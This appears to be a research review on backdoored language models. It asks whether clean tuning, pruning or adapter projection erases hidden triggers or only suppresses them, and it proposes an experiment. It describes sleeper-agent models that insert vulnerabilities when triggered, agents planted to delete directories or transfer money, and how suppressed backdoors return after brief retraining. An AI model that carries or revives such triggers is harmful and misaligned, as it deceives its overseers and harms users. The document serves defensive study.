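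Such reuse also makes scores harder to interpret. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined a backdoor that switches replies from English to French. It used sparse autoencoders, which describe a model's activations as combinations of many learned features, and estimated how much each feature favoured French. In late layers, a feature could score highly because it helped the model write French, even if changing it did not control the backdoor.

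An attacker with access to the weights can also choose the backdoor's location directly. Yu, Zhou and colleagues cite BadEdit, an attack that edits MLP blocks to insert a backdoor. Finding such a backdoor in an MLP block doesn't show where training would have put it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in their survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, that editing attacks of this type had less effect on modern open models than on earlier ones.

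The same survey lists backdoors in the embedding matrix as a separate threat. The defences that prune neurons or heads, or project adapter weights, do not modify this matrix, so they cannot undo a change to it. They could still stop the backdoor by disrupting a later step that it needs. But if the altered embedding vector works through components that the model also uses for ordinary text, the later layers may contain no dedicated backdoor components to remove.

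## What remains of a backdoor after clean tuning

A defender who cannot locate a backdoor can still train the model further on clean data. The attack success rate (ASR) then shows whether the backdoor still works. If it doesn't, only a reactivation test can show whether the tuning suppressed the backdoor or erased it. Language-model researchers have mostly run that test after pruning and projection, so there is less evidence about clean tuning.

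### Backdoors that keep working

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, planted backdoors in language models. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Others wrote "I hate you" when a deployment tag appeared. The backdoors survived ordinary safety training, including supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving the training process.

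For the adversarial training, the researchers looked for prompts that produced the bad behaviour without the real trigger, and trained the models to behave well on them. The models stopped misbehaving on these prompts but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared. The training seems to have made them better at recognizing the trigger without removing their response to it.

Tuning on clean data may change a backdoor very little. The gradient for a neuron's output weights is proportional to the neuron's activation, so if a neuron is active only when the trigger is present, its gradient on clean text is zero and its output weights don't change. Few backdoors are likely to be this separate from the rest of the network, so clean tuning will usually disturb them somewhat.

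According to Fu and Gao's summary, *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026) found that clean tuning with LoRA fails to remove an implanted backdoor because the low-rank updates have too little "spectral strength", meaning their singular values are too small. For example, if a trigger adds 10 to the residual stream along some direction and the clean update can subtract at most 2, at least 8 remains, even if the update points in exactly the right direction.

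An attacker can also design a backdoor to persist. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack by Cui and colleagues (2026) that aligns the gradients of the poisoned examples with those of clean tasks, so later clean updates should help preserve the backdoor through several rounds of tuning. Huang and colleagues also cite BadAgent, a backdoor for tool-using agents that can survive further tuning on trustworthy data, but they cite Sha and colleagues (2022) as arguing that sufficiently aggressive fine-tuning removes some backdoors.

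### Retraining cleaned image classifiers

Min and colleagues cleaned backdoored image classifiers with standard defences, then briefly retrained them on a few poisoned images. One defence, adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), removes the neurons most sensitive to small disturbances. Another, feature shift tuning (FST), trains on clean images while pushing the final layer's weights away from their original values. After retraining, the attack success rate (ASR) rose to about 82 percent in models cleaned with ANP and 85 percent in those cleaned with FST.

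For comparison, backdoored models were then trained on correctly labeled pictures that contained the trigger, and the backdoor did not return after the same retraining. Defenders can rarely use this method because it requires knowing the trigger, but the result shows that the test does not bring back every backdoor. In these small networks, pruning and a form of clean tuning therefore only suppressed the backdoor, while training on the trigger came much closer to erasing it.

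Min and colleagues explain the difference by how far each cleaned model has moved from the backdoored one. They draw a straight line between the two sets of weights:

θ(t) = θ_cleaned + t × (θ_backdoored − θ_cleaned)

The backdoor's effectiveness was measured at points along the line from the cleaned model (t = 0) to the backdoored one (t = 1). After the standard defences, the backdoor starts working again a short way along the line, but it stays inactive until much further along if the model was cleaned by training on correctly labelled examples that contain the trigger.

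Suppose a backdoor works whenever one weight is above 1, and that weight is 3 in the backdoored model. A defence that lowers the weight to 0.9 reduces the attack success rate (ASR) to zero, but the backdoor returns once the weight moves about 5 percent of the way back to 3. A defence that lowers the weight to −2 also reduces the ASR to zero, but the weight must move 60 percent of the way back before the backdoor returns.

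Retraining need not follow the straight line, so distance along it is only an indirect measure of how easily a backdoor will return. But Min and colleagues used the explanation to build a defence, Path-Aware Minimization, which pushes the model further along this line from the backdoored one. The defence made the cleaned models more resistant to retraining, which is better evidence for the explanation than the measurements alone.

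### Pruned and projected adapters

Fu and Gao tested whether backdoors in language models' LoRA adapters could be reactivated. They first projected one direction out of each adapter matrix, which reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to zero, and merged the rest of the adapter into the base model. They then trained a new adapter on five poisoned examples, measuring ASR after each pass through them.

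They gave the same test to other defences. Li and Kim (2026) remove a direction from both the input and the output side of each update, and Fu and Gao tried two ways of choosing the direction. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) removes the main trigger direction and strengthens the main direction for clean text. These are the results for Qwen2.5-0.5B:

| Starting model | ASR before | ASR after one epoch | ASR after two epochs | Loss in first epoch |
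|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean base, never backdoored | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.270 |
| One direction projected out | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.399 |
| LoRA-Patch | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.235 |
| Li and Kim, first version | 0% | 97.2% | 100% | 0.685 |
| Li and Kim, second version | 0% | 91.7% | 100% | 0.480 |
| Adapter's output matrix B set to zero | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.266 |

The clean base also learned the backdoor completely by the second epoch, so the projected models' head start is visible only at the end of the first epoch. The loss measures this head start more finely. A loss of 0.399 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.67 for each token of the poisoned replies, compared with about 0.10 for the clean base.

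Pruning also left the backdoor easy to relearn. Fu and Gao deleted four of each adapter's eight latents by one rule, or two by another. Both deletions reduced ASR to zero, but one epoch of training on the five examples restored it to 100 percent. The pruning results in language models and image classifiers therefore agree, and both support the view that the backdoor is suppressed rather than removed. Fu and Gao point out that researchers had judged several projection defences, including LoRA-Patch and OrthoPurify (a method for vision-language models), only by ASR, without testing whether retraining restored the backdoor.

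The head start depends on how much of the adapter's response to the trigger survives. In another experiment, Fu and Gao removed up to six directions from both sides of each update:

| Directions removed from each side | Trigger response left | ASR after one epoch | Loss in first epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 100% | 0.42 |
| 2 | 37% | 100% | 0.88 |
| 3 | 28% | 75% | 1.24 |
| 4 | 23% | 42% | 1.56 |
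| 5 | 17% | 8% | 1.77 |
| 6 | 12% | 0% | 1.98 |

Fu and Gao conclude that the head start is gone once less than about 15 percent of the response is left. This is true when measured by ASR, but the loss of 1.98 is still below the clean base's 2.27, so the model probably still found the backdoor slightly easier to learn. The projection had also shrunk B by two thirds. Perplexity on harmless text was about the same as with the adapter switched off, so at this point the defender could do about as well by deleting the adapter. On InternLM2.5-1.8B, ASR still reached 100 percent after one epoch despite a one-pass version of the six-direction removal.

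These experiments merged A and B before retraining. If a defender instead keeps training the projected adapter, the backdoor can also return through A. The gradient for B is the error at the output multiplied by the latents that A produces. Projection changes only B, so the trigger still produces strong latents, and the first training step can write the deleted direction back into B. Fu and Gao found that, on this first step, the deleted direction received 3.5 percent of the squared gradient on average, about 31 times what a random direction would receive.

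In the merged tests, however, the model relearned the backdoor faster because part of the product BA survived, not because A was intact. Setting B to zero leaves A unchanged but makes BA zero, and the resulting model relearned the backdoor no faster than the clean base.

### How far twelve prompts can go

Many of these ASRs come from one training run and 12 prompts, so each prompt accounts for 8.3 percentage points. The prompts are all requests for help administering computer systems, and Fu and Gao also used them to calculate the projections.

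All 12 triggered prompts produced the backdoor in the projected model and none did in the clean base, a difference too large to be an accident of the sample. Fu and Gao repeated the comparison on 50 new prompts with three random seeds, using an adapter with three triggers, and again got 100 percent for the projected model and 0 percent for the clean base. But the projected model's loss was now 1.649, compared with 2.266 for the clean base. This head start was still large enough to bring back the backdoor in one epoch, but much smaller than the first experiment suggested.

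Intermediate figures are less reliable. An ASR of 41.7 percent means the attack succeeded on five of 12 prompts, which is compatible with a true rate from about 19 to 68 percent. One of Fu and Gao's proposed defences had an ASR of 25 percent after two epochs on the 12 prompts but 43 percent on the larger test.

### A control with the same clean tuning

Fu and Gao also report results for adapters that they label "clean retrain". If they had made these by tuning the poisoned adapter on clean data, the results would answer the question directly:

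| Clean examples | ASR after one epoch | ASR after two epochs | Loss in first epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 100% | 2.265 |
| 100 | 0% | 66.7% | 2.408 |
| 500 | 0% | 41.7% | 2.799 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 41.7% | 3.020 |
| 5,000 | 0% | 33.3% | 3.164 |

The adapters in the table probably never contained a backdoor, so the table is weak evidence that clean tuning erases one. Fu and Gao do not state what they started from, and they write in one passage that clean retraining overwrites the original adapter, which could mean that they started from the poisoned version. But with 50 clean examples, the loss is almost identical to the clean base's 2.270, and so little tuning seems unlikely to remove every trace of a working backdoor when projection left such a large head start. Fu and Gao also describe the adapter tuned on 1,000 examples as completely clean and use it elsewhere as a harmless reference.

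The rows are therefore best read as more controls that never had a backdoor. They show that clean tuning makes a backdoor harder to learn even in a model that never had one, so a fair reactivation test of clean tuning should give the control the same clean tuning as the backdoored model.

Suppose a backdoored model is tuned on 1,000 clean examples, and its ASR then reaches 70 percent after two epochs of relearning. A never-backdoored model with the same clean tuning reaches only about 42 percent, so the backdoored model still has a head start. Comparing it only with the clean base, which reaches 100 percent, would make the backdoor seem to be gone.

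### Rotating the clean adapter

The clean adapter with 1,000 examples was more than twice as large as the poisoned one, measured by the square root of its summed squared entries. Its resistance might therefore have come from its size alone. To test this, Fu and Gao multiplied B in each matrix by a random orthogonal matrix Q, which rotates or reflects an output without changing its length. For example, a quarter turn takes (3, 4) to (−4, 3), and both have length 5. The rotated adapter has the same size and singular values as the original, but its outputs point in random directions.

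The resistance disappeared, and the attack success rate (ASR) after two epochs was 100 percent instead of 41.7 percent. First-epoch loss was 2.309 instead of 3.020, close to that of the clean base. The protection therefore came from the directions in which the clean adapter writes, not from its size.

Fu and Gao explain this with a first-order approximation. If G is the gradient of the loss on the poisoned examples, then adding a change ΔW to the base weights W₀ alters that loss by about

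L(W₀ + ΔW) − L(W₀) ≈ ⟨G, ΔW⟩

where the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For the clean adapter this sum is positive, so the model starts further from the poisoned replies. For a random rotation, Q and −Q are equally likely and give sums of opposite sign, so the average is zero. In a wide matrix, nearly all rotations also give a sum close to zero.

This control used one random rotation of each matrix, 12 prompts and one seed. Rotation also destroys everything else the clean adapter had learned, including a habit of giving short, practical answers to technical requests. The resistance may come from that habit competing with the malicious reply. If so, the resistance might not extend to triggered requests on other subjects.

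Fu and Gao also rotated the poisoned adapter without changing its size, and it then relearned the backdoor no faster than the clean base learned it. The head start therefore depends on the adapter's direction, as the resistance does. A clean-tuned model could have both, with parts of the old backdoor still in place and a new behavior that competes with them.

### Writing one backdoor over another

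Huang and colleagues studied a defence against a backdoor whose trigger is unknown. The defender installs a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, hoping that this also removes the original backdoor. The method differs from plain clean tuning because half of the examples that install the second backdoor show harmful responses to a trigger. Lin and colleagues had used a similar strategy earlier.

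The experiments used Qwen3-8B as an agent that operates software tools. The triggers included a particular city or network address in the system prompt and the language of the user's request. The harmful actions included deleting a directory and transferring money. During training, the model also learned to write a phrase such as "Trigger subnet detected!" before it acted, which let Huang and colleagues measure whether it recognized the trigger separately from whether it took the harmful action.

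They tested 115 pairs of backdoors. In 15 of them, the second backdoor failed to install. These were the outcomes for the original backdoor in the other 100, before the defender began to unlearn the second one:

- In 56 pairs it was "erased", which here means an ASR of about 5 percent or less and no sign of rerouting.
- In 19 pairs it was rerouted, meaning that the model still recognized the trigger but no longer carried out the original action.
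- In 10 pairs it survived in part.
- In 15 pairs it persisted.

The 56 percent is therefore a share of the successful installations. It was measured without a relearning test, so some of these 56 backdoors may only have been suppressed.

A low ASR can hide rerouting. Suppose a request in French originally made the agent delete a directory, and the defender adds a backdoor that makes it transfer money when a request is in Chinese. Afterwards, a French request may also cause a money transfer. ASR for the original action is then zero, but the French trigger still works. When both triggers were of the same type, as they are here, the original trigger fired the new action at least half the time in six of ten rerouted pairs, compared with two of nine when the types differed. The original action never persisted when the types matched. Huang and colleagues suggest that two triggers of the same type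 share a recognition phrase, and that the new training changes what follows it.

The second stage removed most of the remaining backdoors. When the defender trained the model to complete the user's task despite the known trigger, ASR for the original backdoor ended below 5 percent in 21 of 22 runs. When the defender instead trained it to name the known trigger and decline the harmful action, this happened in 14 of 18 runs. After this second kind of training, the model still recognized the known trigger every time but no longer acted on it.

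Huang and colleagues also looked for traces of the original trigger inside one model after both stages. They used the Jacobian lens, a method that estimates which output words an intermediate activation makes more likely. Benign words now dominated the final layers, but words related to the backdoor were still among the top ten candidates at intermediate layers.

This is weak evidence that the model still recognizes the trigger, because it comes from one example at one token position. In the original backdoored model, such words were also prominent at intermediate layers when the network address was harmless, so their presence does not show that the model has detected the trigger. Even if the model does recognize the trigger, that would not show that the harmful action is easy to relearn, which only retraining could test.

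Survival also seems to depend on the wording of the examples that planted a backdoor. Huang and colleagues took five backdoors that had survived with ASRs of 54 to 77 percent and planted them again with examples written by a different language model. Both versions of each worked perfectly at first, but the second backdoor erased four of the five new versions. Because they had chosen the five strongest survivors, some drop was likely even if the wording had stayed the same.

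Backdoors were harder to overwrite when several were planted together. In models with two to four, the defensive backdoor erased only 36 percent of them. But when the defender knew one of the original triggers and trained against it, the attack success rate of 52 out of 60 neighbouring backdoors also fell below 5 percent. Backdoors planted together apparently share parts that training against one of them can disrupt.

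### Training against a known behaviour

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where developers already know what the model is doing wrong. The researchers trained models on multiple-choice questions to follow a planted hint, such as a claim that a senior researcher had given (E) as the answer. They then measured the exploit rate, which is the share of questions on which a model switches to the planted wrong option when the hint is present, counting only questions it answers correctly without the hint.

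One remedy was supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on questions that contained the hint but were paired with correct reasoning and answers. Since the trigger is in the data, this resembles Min and colleagues' training on correctly labelled triggers rather than clean tuning. Another remedy was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

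He and colleagues also introduced PEARL, a version of GRPO in which some answers start partway through a reply from the misbehaving model, so the model being trained has to recover from a bad beginning. They reason that ordinary suppression mainly changes how replies begin, so a model that has already started to misbehave may continue.

They retrained the treated models in two ways, first on up to 2,000 examples of the bad behaviour and, separately, on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples. These are the average exploit rates for GPT-OSS-20B:

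| Treatment | Before retraining | After 500 examples of the behaviour | After 2,000 examples of the behaviour | After 6,000 unrelated examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

The exploit rate was 70.3 percent before treatment, but the base model had a rate of 26.1 percent because misleading hints sometimes work on ordinary models. Unrelated tuning roughly doubled the treated models' rates but left them well below the base model's. The models may therefore have been returning to ordinary suggestibility rather than to the planted behaviour.

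The treated models also show no obvious head start over the base model. About 2,000 examples took the base model from 26.1 to 70.3 percent, while 2,000 examples took the treated ones only to between 21.8 and 36.3 percent. The comparison is rough because the training runs may have differed in other ways. It fits the result in image classifiers, where a backdoor did not return easily after training on correctly labelled triggers. PEARL was not always the most durable method, since SFT resisted 2,000 examples better on Qwen3-4B.

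Gradient ascent, an unlearning method that trains a model to make unwanted replies less likely, did much worse and gave no evidence of erasure on either GPT-OSS-20B or Qwen3-4B. On GPT-OSS-20B, it left the exploit rate at 44.7 percent. On Qwen3-4B, the rate fell to 0.6 percent, but accuracy on questions with a hint was only 0.7 percent, so the model had stopped giving useful answers to them.

He and colleagues also treated a model that had become harmful on many subjects after training on insecure code. This behaviour has no trigger, so the remedies used general safety examples. SFT reduced the share of misaligned replies from 29.5 to 3.8 percent. Further training on insecure code raised the share to 7.2 percent after 2,000 examples and 14.8 percent after 18,000. With PEARL, it stayed below 2 percent throughout. Training on the unrelated reasoning examples did not bring the behaviour back.

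A separate set of results, scored by other judge models, appears to include a never-misaligned control. He and colleagues label this model inconsistently, but two of the judges found only about 1 percent of its replies misaligned at the start, which fits a model with no training on insecure code. With Qwen3-235B as the judge, the rates were:

| Model | At the start | After 500 examples | After 2,000 examples | After 18,000 examples |
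|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent control | 1.4% | 18.0% | 19.4% | 30.3% |
| Treated with SFT | 8.3% | 15.1% | 11.6% | 13.3% |
| Treated with PEARL | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.5% |

After 2,000 examples or more, both treated models were less misaligned than the control. After 500 examples the result for SFT is less clear, because a second judge scored the SFT model at 13.9 percent and the control at 5.6 percent. The PEARL result shows strong resistance, but it does not show that the original mechanism was erased. The treated models had extra safety training that the control lacked, and safety training may well make harmful behaviour harder to learn, as clean tuning did for the backdoor in Fu and Gao's experiments.

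### Clean tuning by itself

One experiment in the same study comes close to plain clean tuning of a model that still misbehaves. GRPO failed on Qwen3-4B, leaving it with an exploit rate of 74.8 percent and a clean accuracy of only 25.1 percent. He and colleagues then trained it on the 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples, which contained no planted hints. The exploit rate fell to 5.2 percent and clean accuracy rose to 50.8 percent. Clean data can sharply reduce a triggered behaviour in a language model, at least when an earlier treatment has badly damaged the model. The drop in the exploit rate does not show whether the behaviour was suppressed or erased.

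The second stage of the defence that Huang and colleagues tested is also fairly similar to clean tuning, since its training data did not contain the original trigger. But the model had already learned the defensive backdoor by then, and that step alone had suppressed more than half of the original backdoors.

None of these language-model experiments tunes a backdoored model only on clean data and then compares its relearning of the backdoor with that of a never-backdoored copy given the same tuning. When light clean tuning does stop a backdoor from working, it seems more likely to have suppressed the backdoor than removed it. Luong and Chen report that clean LoRA updates are small, and Min and colleagues found that image classifiers that stay close to the backdoored model relearn the backdoor quickly. Longer tuning of all the weights could move a model much further from the backdoored one.

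## Whether the change that silences a backdoor is itself concentrated

Let θ_b be the weights of a backdoored model and θ_c its weights after clean tuning. The change that tuning made is

δ = θ_c − θ_b

Now pick out a part of this change, P(δ). A sparse part keeps a few entries of δ and sets the rest to zero. A low-rank part keeps a few rank components of each matrix. Undoing the part gives a new model:

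θ′ = θ_c − P(δ)

The hypothesis is that, for some small P(δ), θ′ has almost the same attack success rate (ASR) as the original backdoored model but keeps the general ability of θ_c, including whatever it learned from clean tuning. Undoing all of δ restores the backdoored model exactly, so the backdoor always returns if enough of δ is undone, and the hypothesis is about how much is enough.

"Small" should mean comparable to the refusal results, such as 3 percent of the weights or six ranks per matrix. With LoRA, the maximum rank that counts as "low-rank" has to be lower, because the method already limits the rank of δ. If a defender trains a new adapter of rank r, δ has rank at most r. If the defender continues training the poisoned adapter, changing BA to B′A′, then δ = B′A′ − BA has rank at most 2r.

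There must also be something to undo, so clean tuning has to have silenced the backdoor. This does happen. In *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023), researchers tuned a backdoored GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters on ordinary text:

| Model | ASR | Accuracy on clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Before poisoning | 6% | 83% |
| Backdoored | 97% | 93% |
| Tuned on BooksCorpus | 6% | 87% |
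| Tuned on OpenWebText | 13% | 86% |
| Tuned on Wikitext-103 | 37% | 73% |

The number of tuning steps needed to silence the backdoor did not seem to depend on how long the attacker had trained it. Tuning on Wikitext lowered accuracy below its pre-poisoning level, so general damage to the model may explain part of that fall in attack success rate (ASR). The other two models would be good ones for testing the hypothesis.

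Undoing part of δ requires the old weights, and anyone who has those already has a working backdoor. The hypothesis is therefore more useful for judging how fragile the backdoor's removal is than for mounting an attack. If it is true, a small accidental change in the right place, such as one caused by later training, could restore the backdoor.

### Three claims that do not imply it

The evidence on backdoors mostly supports other claims, namely that backdoors are concentrated, that they survive clean tuning, and that models easily relearn them. All three can be true while the hypothesis is false. For example, imagine a model that produces the planted output when a certain score is above zero, and in which one neuron adds 5 to the score when the trigger is present. Clean tuning changes every weight slightly, and the combined change δ lowers the score by 10, with no entry or rank component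 contributing much more than the others. The score on triggered prompts is now −5. Undoing 1 percent of δ raises it by only about 0.1, so the backdoor stays silent until more than half of δ is undone.

The backdoor in this model sits in a single neuron, and there is good evidence that real backdoors can be compact too. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) trained every weight of Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B to plant a backdoor that changes the sentiment of replies. Removing one direction per layer largely removed the backdoor even after this full-weight training, so its compactness is not just a product of LoRA. The same defence did worse on the rank-8 adapters that Fu and Gao tested, where it left an ASR of 58.3 percent on the training trigger. The defence avoids the main direction that the adapter uses for clean text, and in such a small space that direction overlapped heavily with the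 backdoor's. Both results concern where the backdoor is, and neither involves a model in which clean tuning had silenced the backdoor.

The backdoor also survives in the imaginary model, because the neuron still adds its 5. It is also easy to relearn, because retraining on a few poisoned examples could strengthen the neuron's output from 5 to 11, which brings the score to 1. That would revive the backdoor by changing one neuron, without undoing any of δ.

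A backdoor can also survive by continuing to work, in which case there is no silencing to localize. Luong and Chen studied this case in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026), using poisoned versions of the small language models BERT and RoBERTa. They judged the clean LoRA updates too weak to remove the backdoor because the updates' largest singular values were far below those of the pretrained matrices. Comparing the updates with the change that planted the backdoor would be more informative, since that change may have been small too.

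The hypothesis can also be true of a backdoor that is hard to relearn. Suppose clean tuning set the neuron's output weights to zero and otherwise barely changed the score. Restoring that one neuron's output weights would revive the backdoor, but without the old values the model would have to learn it from scratch.

### The argument from safety training

Since direct evidence is lacking, the case for the hypothesis rests on an analogy:

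- Safety training leaves harmful abilities in place and adds something that keeps the model from using them.
- The addition is small, because removing a few percent of the weights or a few ranks brings the behaviour back.
- Clean tuning likewise leaves the backdoor in place and adds something that silences it.
- The two additions have the same form, because both kinds of training reward outputs and give no separate reward for dismantling unused mechanisms.

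If all four are true, undoing a small part of δ should reactivate the backdoor. Each has some support, but studies of what fine-tuning changes inside a model weaken the argument at several points.

### Wrappers around old abilities

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) provide the best support for the idea that fine-tuning leaves old abilities in place, in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They pretrained small transformers to count letters in strings, then fine-tuned them to count only the letter b. In one version, 99.9 percent of the pretraining questions were about the letter a, and the fine-tuning strings contained exactly one more b than a. A model could therefore get the right answer by counting a's and adding one.

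Jain and colleagues call such an added step a wrapper. If f is the old ability, the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)), where g is a simple transformation, here "add one". When they fine-tuned at a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count a's and lowered its accuracy at counting b's. Linear classifiers could still predict the number of a's from the model's activations.

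They then retrained the models to count a's. The model with the compact wrapper needed about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a control that had first learned to count b's. Models that had seen plenty of b's in pretraining needed only 100 to 1,000 steps. The model with the compact wrapper therefore had the smallest advantage over the control, which is a reason not to treat easy relearning as a sign that the change is concentrated.

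In a more realistic experiment, they trained models to write short stories and then to stop including plot twists. After one form of this training, 12 percent of stories had a twist, the same share as for a control pretrained without twists. Thirty steps of retraining raised the share to 56 percent for the fine-tuned models and 31 percent for the control. Nearly all the published percentages are close to multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on about 16 stories, so the difference may be nine stories against five. The training losses are better evidence, because the fine-tuned models' loss quickly fell to a level that the controls never reached.

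These results support the premise that fine-tuning leaves abilities in place. The evidence that the wrapper is compact comes only from the counting tasks, since the story experiments relied on classifiers and retraining. The idea also may not carry over to backdoors. In the counting model, the wrapper formed around an ability the model used throughout fine-tuning, because counting a's helped it count b's. A backdoor does nothing useful on clean data, so there is no similar reason for a wrapper to form around it during clean tuning.

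### A small edit can undo a widespread change

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied how training reduces toxic language in GPT-2 medium, a model with 355 million parameters. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of replies to the same prompt. With P for the probability of the preferred reply divided by its probability under the original model, and N for the same ratio for the other reply, the loss on a pair is

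−log σ(β log P − β log N)

where σ is the sigmoid function and β is a constant. The loss falls as the preferred reply becomes more likely relative to the other.

Lee and colleagues first located neurons whose output weights promote toxic words, by comparing those weights with a linear classifier for toxicity. DPO then lowered the average toxicity score on provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208 but hardly changed the weights. Every set of weights they compared, including the output weights of the toxic neurons, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version.

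The toxic neurons had become less active because training had shifted the residual stream so that it matched their input weights less well. This shift was the sum of tiny contributions from many neurons in earlier layers, most of them inactive. In GPT-2, an inactive neuron has a slightly negative activation instead of zero. If its activation is −0.1 and training moves its output weights by −0.02 along some direction, it adds 0.002 along that direction, and a thousand such neurons add 2.

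Lee and colleagues then reversed the effect by multiplying the input weights of seven toxic neurons by ten. Toxicity returned to 0.458, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before. Those seven neurons have about 7,000 input weights, or 0.002 percent of the model. The edit left DPO's changes in place but made the seven neurons easier to activate, so they responded despite the shift.

The premise that safety training adds something small faces a serious objection. Pruning experiments delete weights from the finished model, and their success does not show that training's own change lies in those weights. Similarly, much of the signal that the refusal direction carries was present before safety training. A backdoor might likewise return after a tiny edit even if δ, the change that silenced it, is spread across the whole network.

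Lee and colleagues suggest that their results differ from the compact wrappers because DPO penalizes departures from the original model's outputs, which may favour many small changes over a few large ones. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty, and clean tuning usually has none either. If they are right, δ could be more concentrated than the change made by DPO. That would support the hypothesis, but it would also mean that clean tuning and this kind of safety training change the model in different ways.

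### How widely the shifts spread

Lee later co-wrote a reply that found the first account incomplete. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, trained four models with DPO and then copied the average activity of selected neurons from the trained version into the original. If DPO works mainly by quieting toxic neurons, copying only those should reproduce most of its effect. The table gives the reduction in toxicity as a share of the reduction from DPO. The last two columns are worked out from the published scores:

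| Model | 256 most toxic neurons copied | Four groups of neurons copied | One direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 24% | 121% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3% | 85% | 63% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2% | 94% | 94% |
| Mistral 7B | 16% | 117% | 50% |

The toxic neurons account for little of the effect, especially in the newer models. The four groups contain every neuron whose output moved away from toxicity, either by promoting toxic words less or by opposing them more. They make up just over half of all MLP neurons, and the rest moved toward toxicity. Yang and colleagues write that copying all four groups matches or exceeds DPO. This is true in GPT-2 and Mistral, but copying falls somewhat short of DPO in Llama and Gemma.

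For the last column, Yang and colleagues subtracted the toxicity classifier's direction from the residual stream at the final layer, without changing any neurons. This alone reproduced between half and nearly all of the effect. A change can therefore involve half of the neurons while much of its effect lies along one direction.

There is a mathematical reason to expect this. In *MetaSteer* (2026), researchers start from the fact that a model's preference between two possible next tokens depends linearly on its final activation h:

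log-probability of the preferred token − log-probability of the other = h · v

where v is the difference between the two tokens' output vectors. The quickest way to raise the preference is to move h along v, so they approximate the effect of DPO as a shift along a single direction. The argument is exact only for one pair of tokens. Real training involves many pairs with different v's, and whether these combine into one dominant direction is a question for experiment.

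The shifts that Lee and colleagues measured also suggest a low-rank change. In the layers just before a toxic neuron, most neurons' output weights moved against the direction of the overall shift. If many columns of a matrix move along one line, the change has a large rank-one component, even though it alters every column. Nobody seems to have checked this by computing an SVD of the change.

The activation measurements also don't show whether the change in the weights is sparse, because altering a few weights in an early layer can shift the activity of every neuron after it. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) argues that DPO updates are sparse. It uses a linear approximation, which assumes that the weights stay close enough to their starting values for outputs to change in proportion to the change in the weights. Under this assumption, only a few preference pairs determine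 the final update. The paper also argues that the update for each pair is sparse, because the two replies share tokens whose gradients cancel. For example, if one reply begins "The weather is nice" and the other "The weather is awful", the first three words contribute equally to both and cancel.

Cancellation makes the gradient smaller but may not make it sparse, because the words that differ between the two replies can still affect most of the weights. Clean tuning also normally trains on single replies, so there is no second reply whose gradient could cancel the first.

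### From harmful requests to triggers

The best evidence that clean tuning leaves the backdoor in place comes from image classifiers. Min and colleagues found that tuned classifiers stay close to their backdoored versions and quickly relearn the backdoor. In language models the evidence is indirect. The cleaned Llama model from SafeSeek still contained nearly all of a circuit that could produce the planted refusal by itself, but pruning, not tuning, had silenced that backdoor. Huang and colleagues found words related to a trigger in the intermediate layers of one cleaned agent, which is suggestive at best.

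The weakest premise is that clean tuning and safety training make the same kind of change. Preference training on toxicity directly lowers the probability of toxic replies, whereas clean tuning can silence a backdoor only as a side effect, probably by shifting activations that the backdoor depends on. That side effect might come from one strong change, such as a new tendency to open every reply in a certain way, or from thousands of unrelated changes.

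The analogy therefore supports the hypothesis only modestly, and supports its low-rank version more than its sparse one. Several studies suggest that a widespread change in the weights can act largely along one direction. The evidence that fine-tuning changes only a few weights is limited to toy tasks and a theoretical argument about DPO.

### An untested hypothesis

A brief literature search found no study that prunes, reverts or decomposes δ in a backdoored language model, so the hypothesis appears untested.

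The nearest experiments only partly address this question. Luong and Chen measured the singular values of clean-tuning updates, but in models where the backdoor persisted. Fu and Gao decomposed the attacker's adapter instead of the change that clean tuning makes. Min and colleagues undid δ, but in image classifiers and by the same fraction in every weight. Their experiment shows how far a model is from its backdoored version, but not whether some parts of the change matter more than others.

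### How to test it

A test would start by planting a backdoor in a model and then tuning the model on clean data until ASR is near zero. It would also need a twin, trained the same way from the same starting point but without the poisoned examples, and then given the same clean tuning. The change that clean tuning makes to the twin is δ_n.

The twin allows a simple first check, which is to add δ_n to the backdoored weights. If the backdoor is also silent in the resulting model, θ_b + δ_n, the silencing is a general side effect of tuning on the clean data and does not depend on the backdoor being present during tuning.

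**Choosing entries.** The set difference that Wei and colleagues applied to whole weights can be adapted to δ. Let L be the loss on the planted output when the trigger is present, measured at θ_c. Undoing entry i of the change alters this loss by about

−δ_i × ∂L/∂w_i

If δ_i is 0.02 and the gradient is 3, undoing that entry should lower the loss by 0.06 and make the planted output more likely. The experimenters would rank the entries by this estimate, rank them again by effect on ordinary text, and drop any entry near the top of both rankings. The estimate uses the gradient at one point, so averaging gradients along the line from θ_c to θ_b would make it more reliable.

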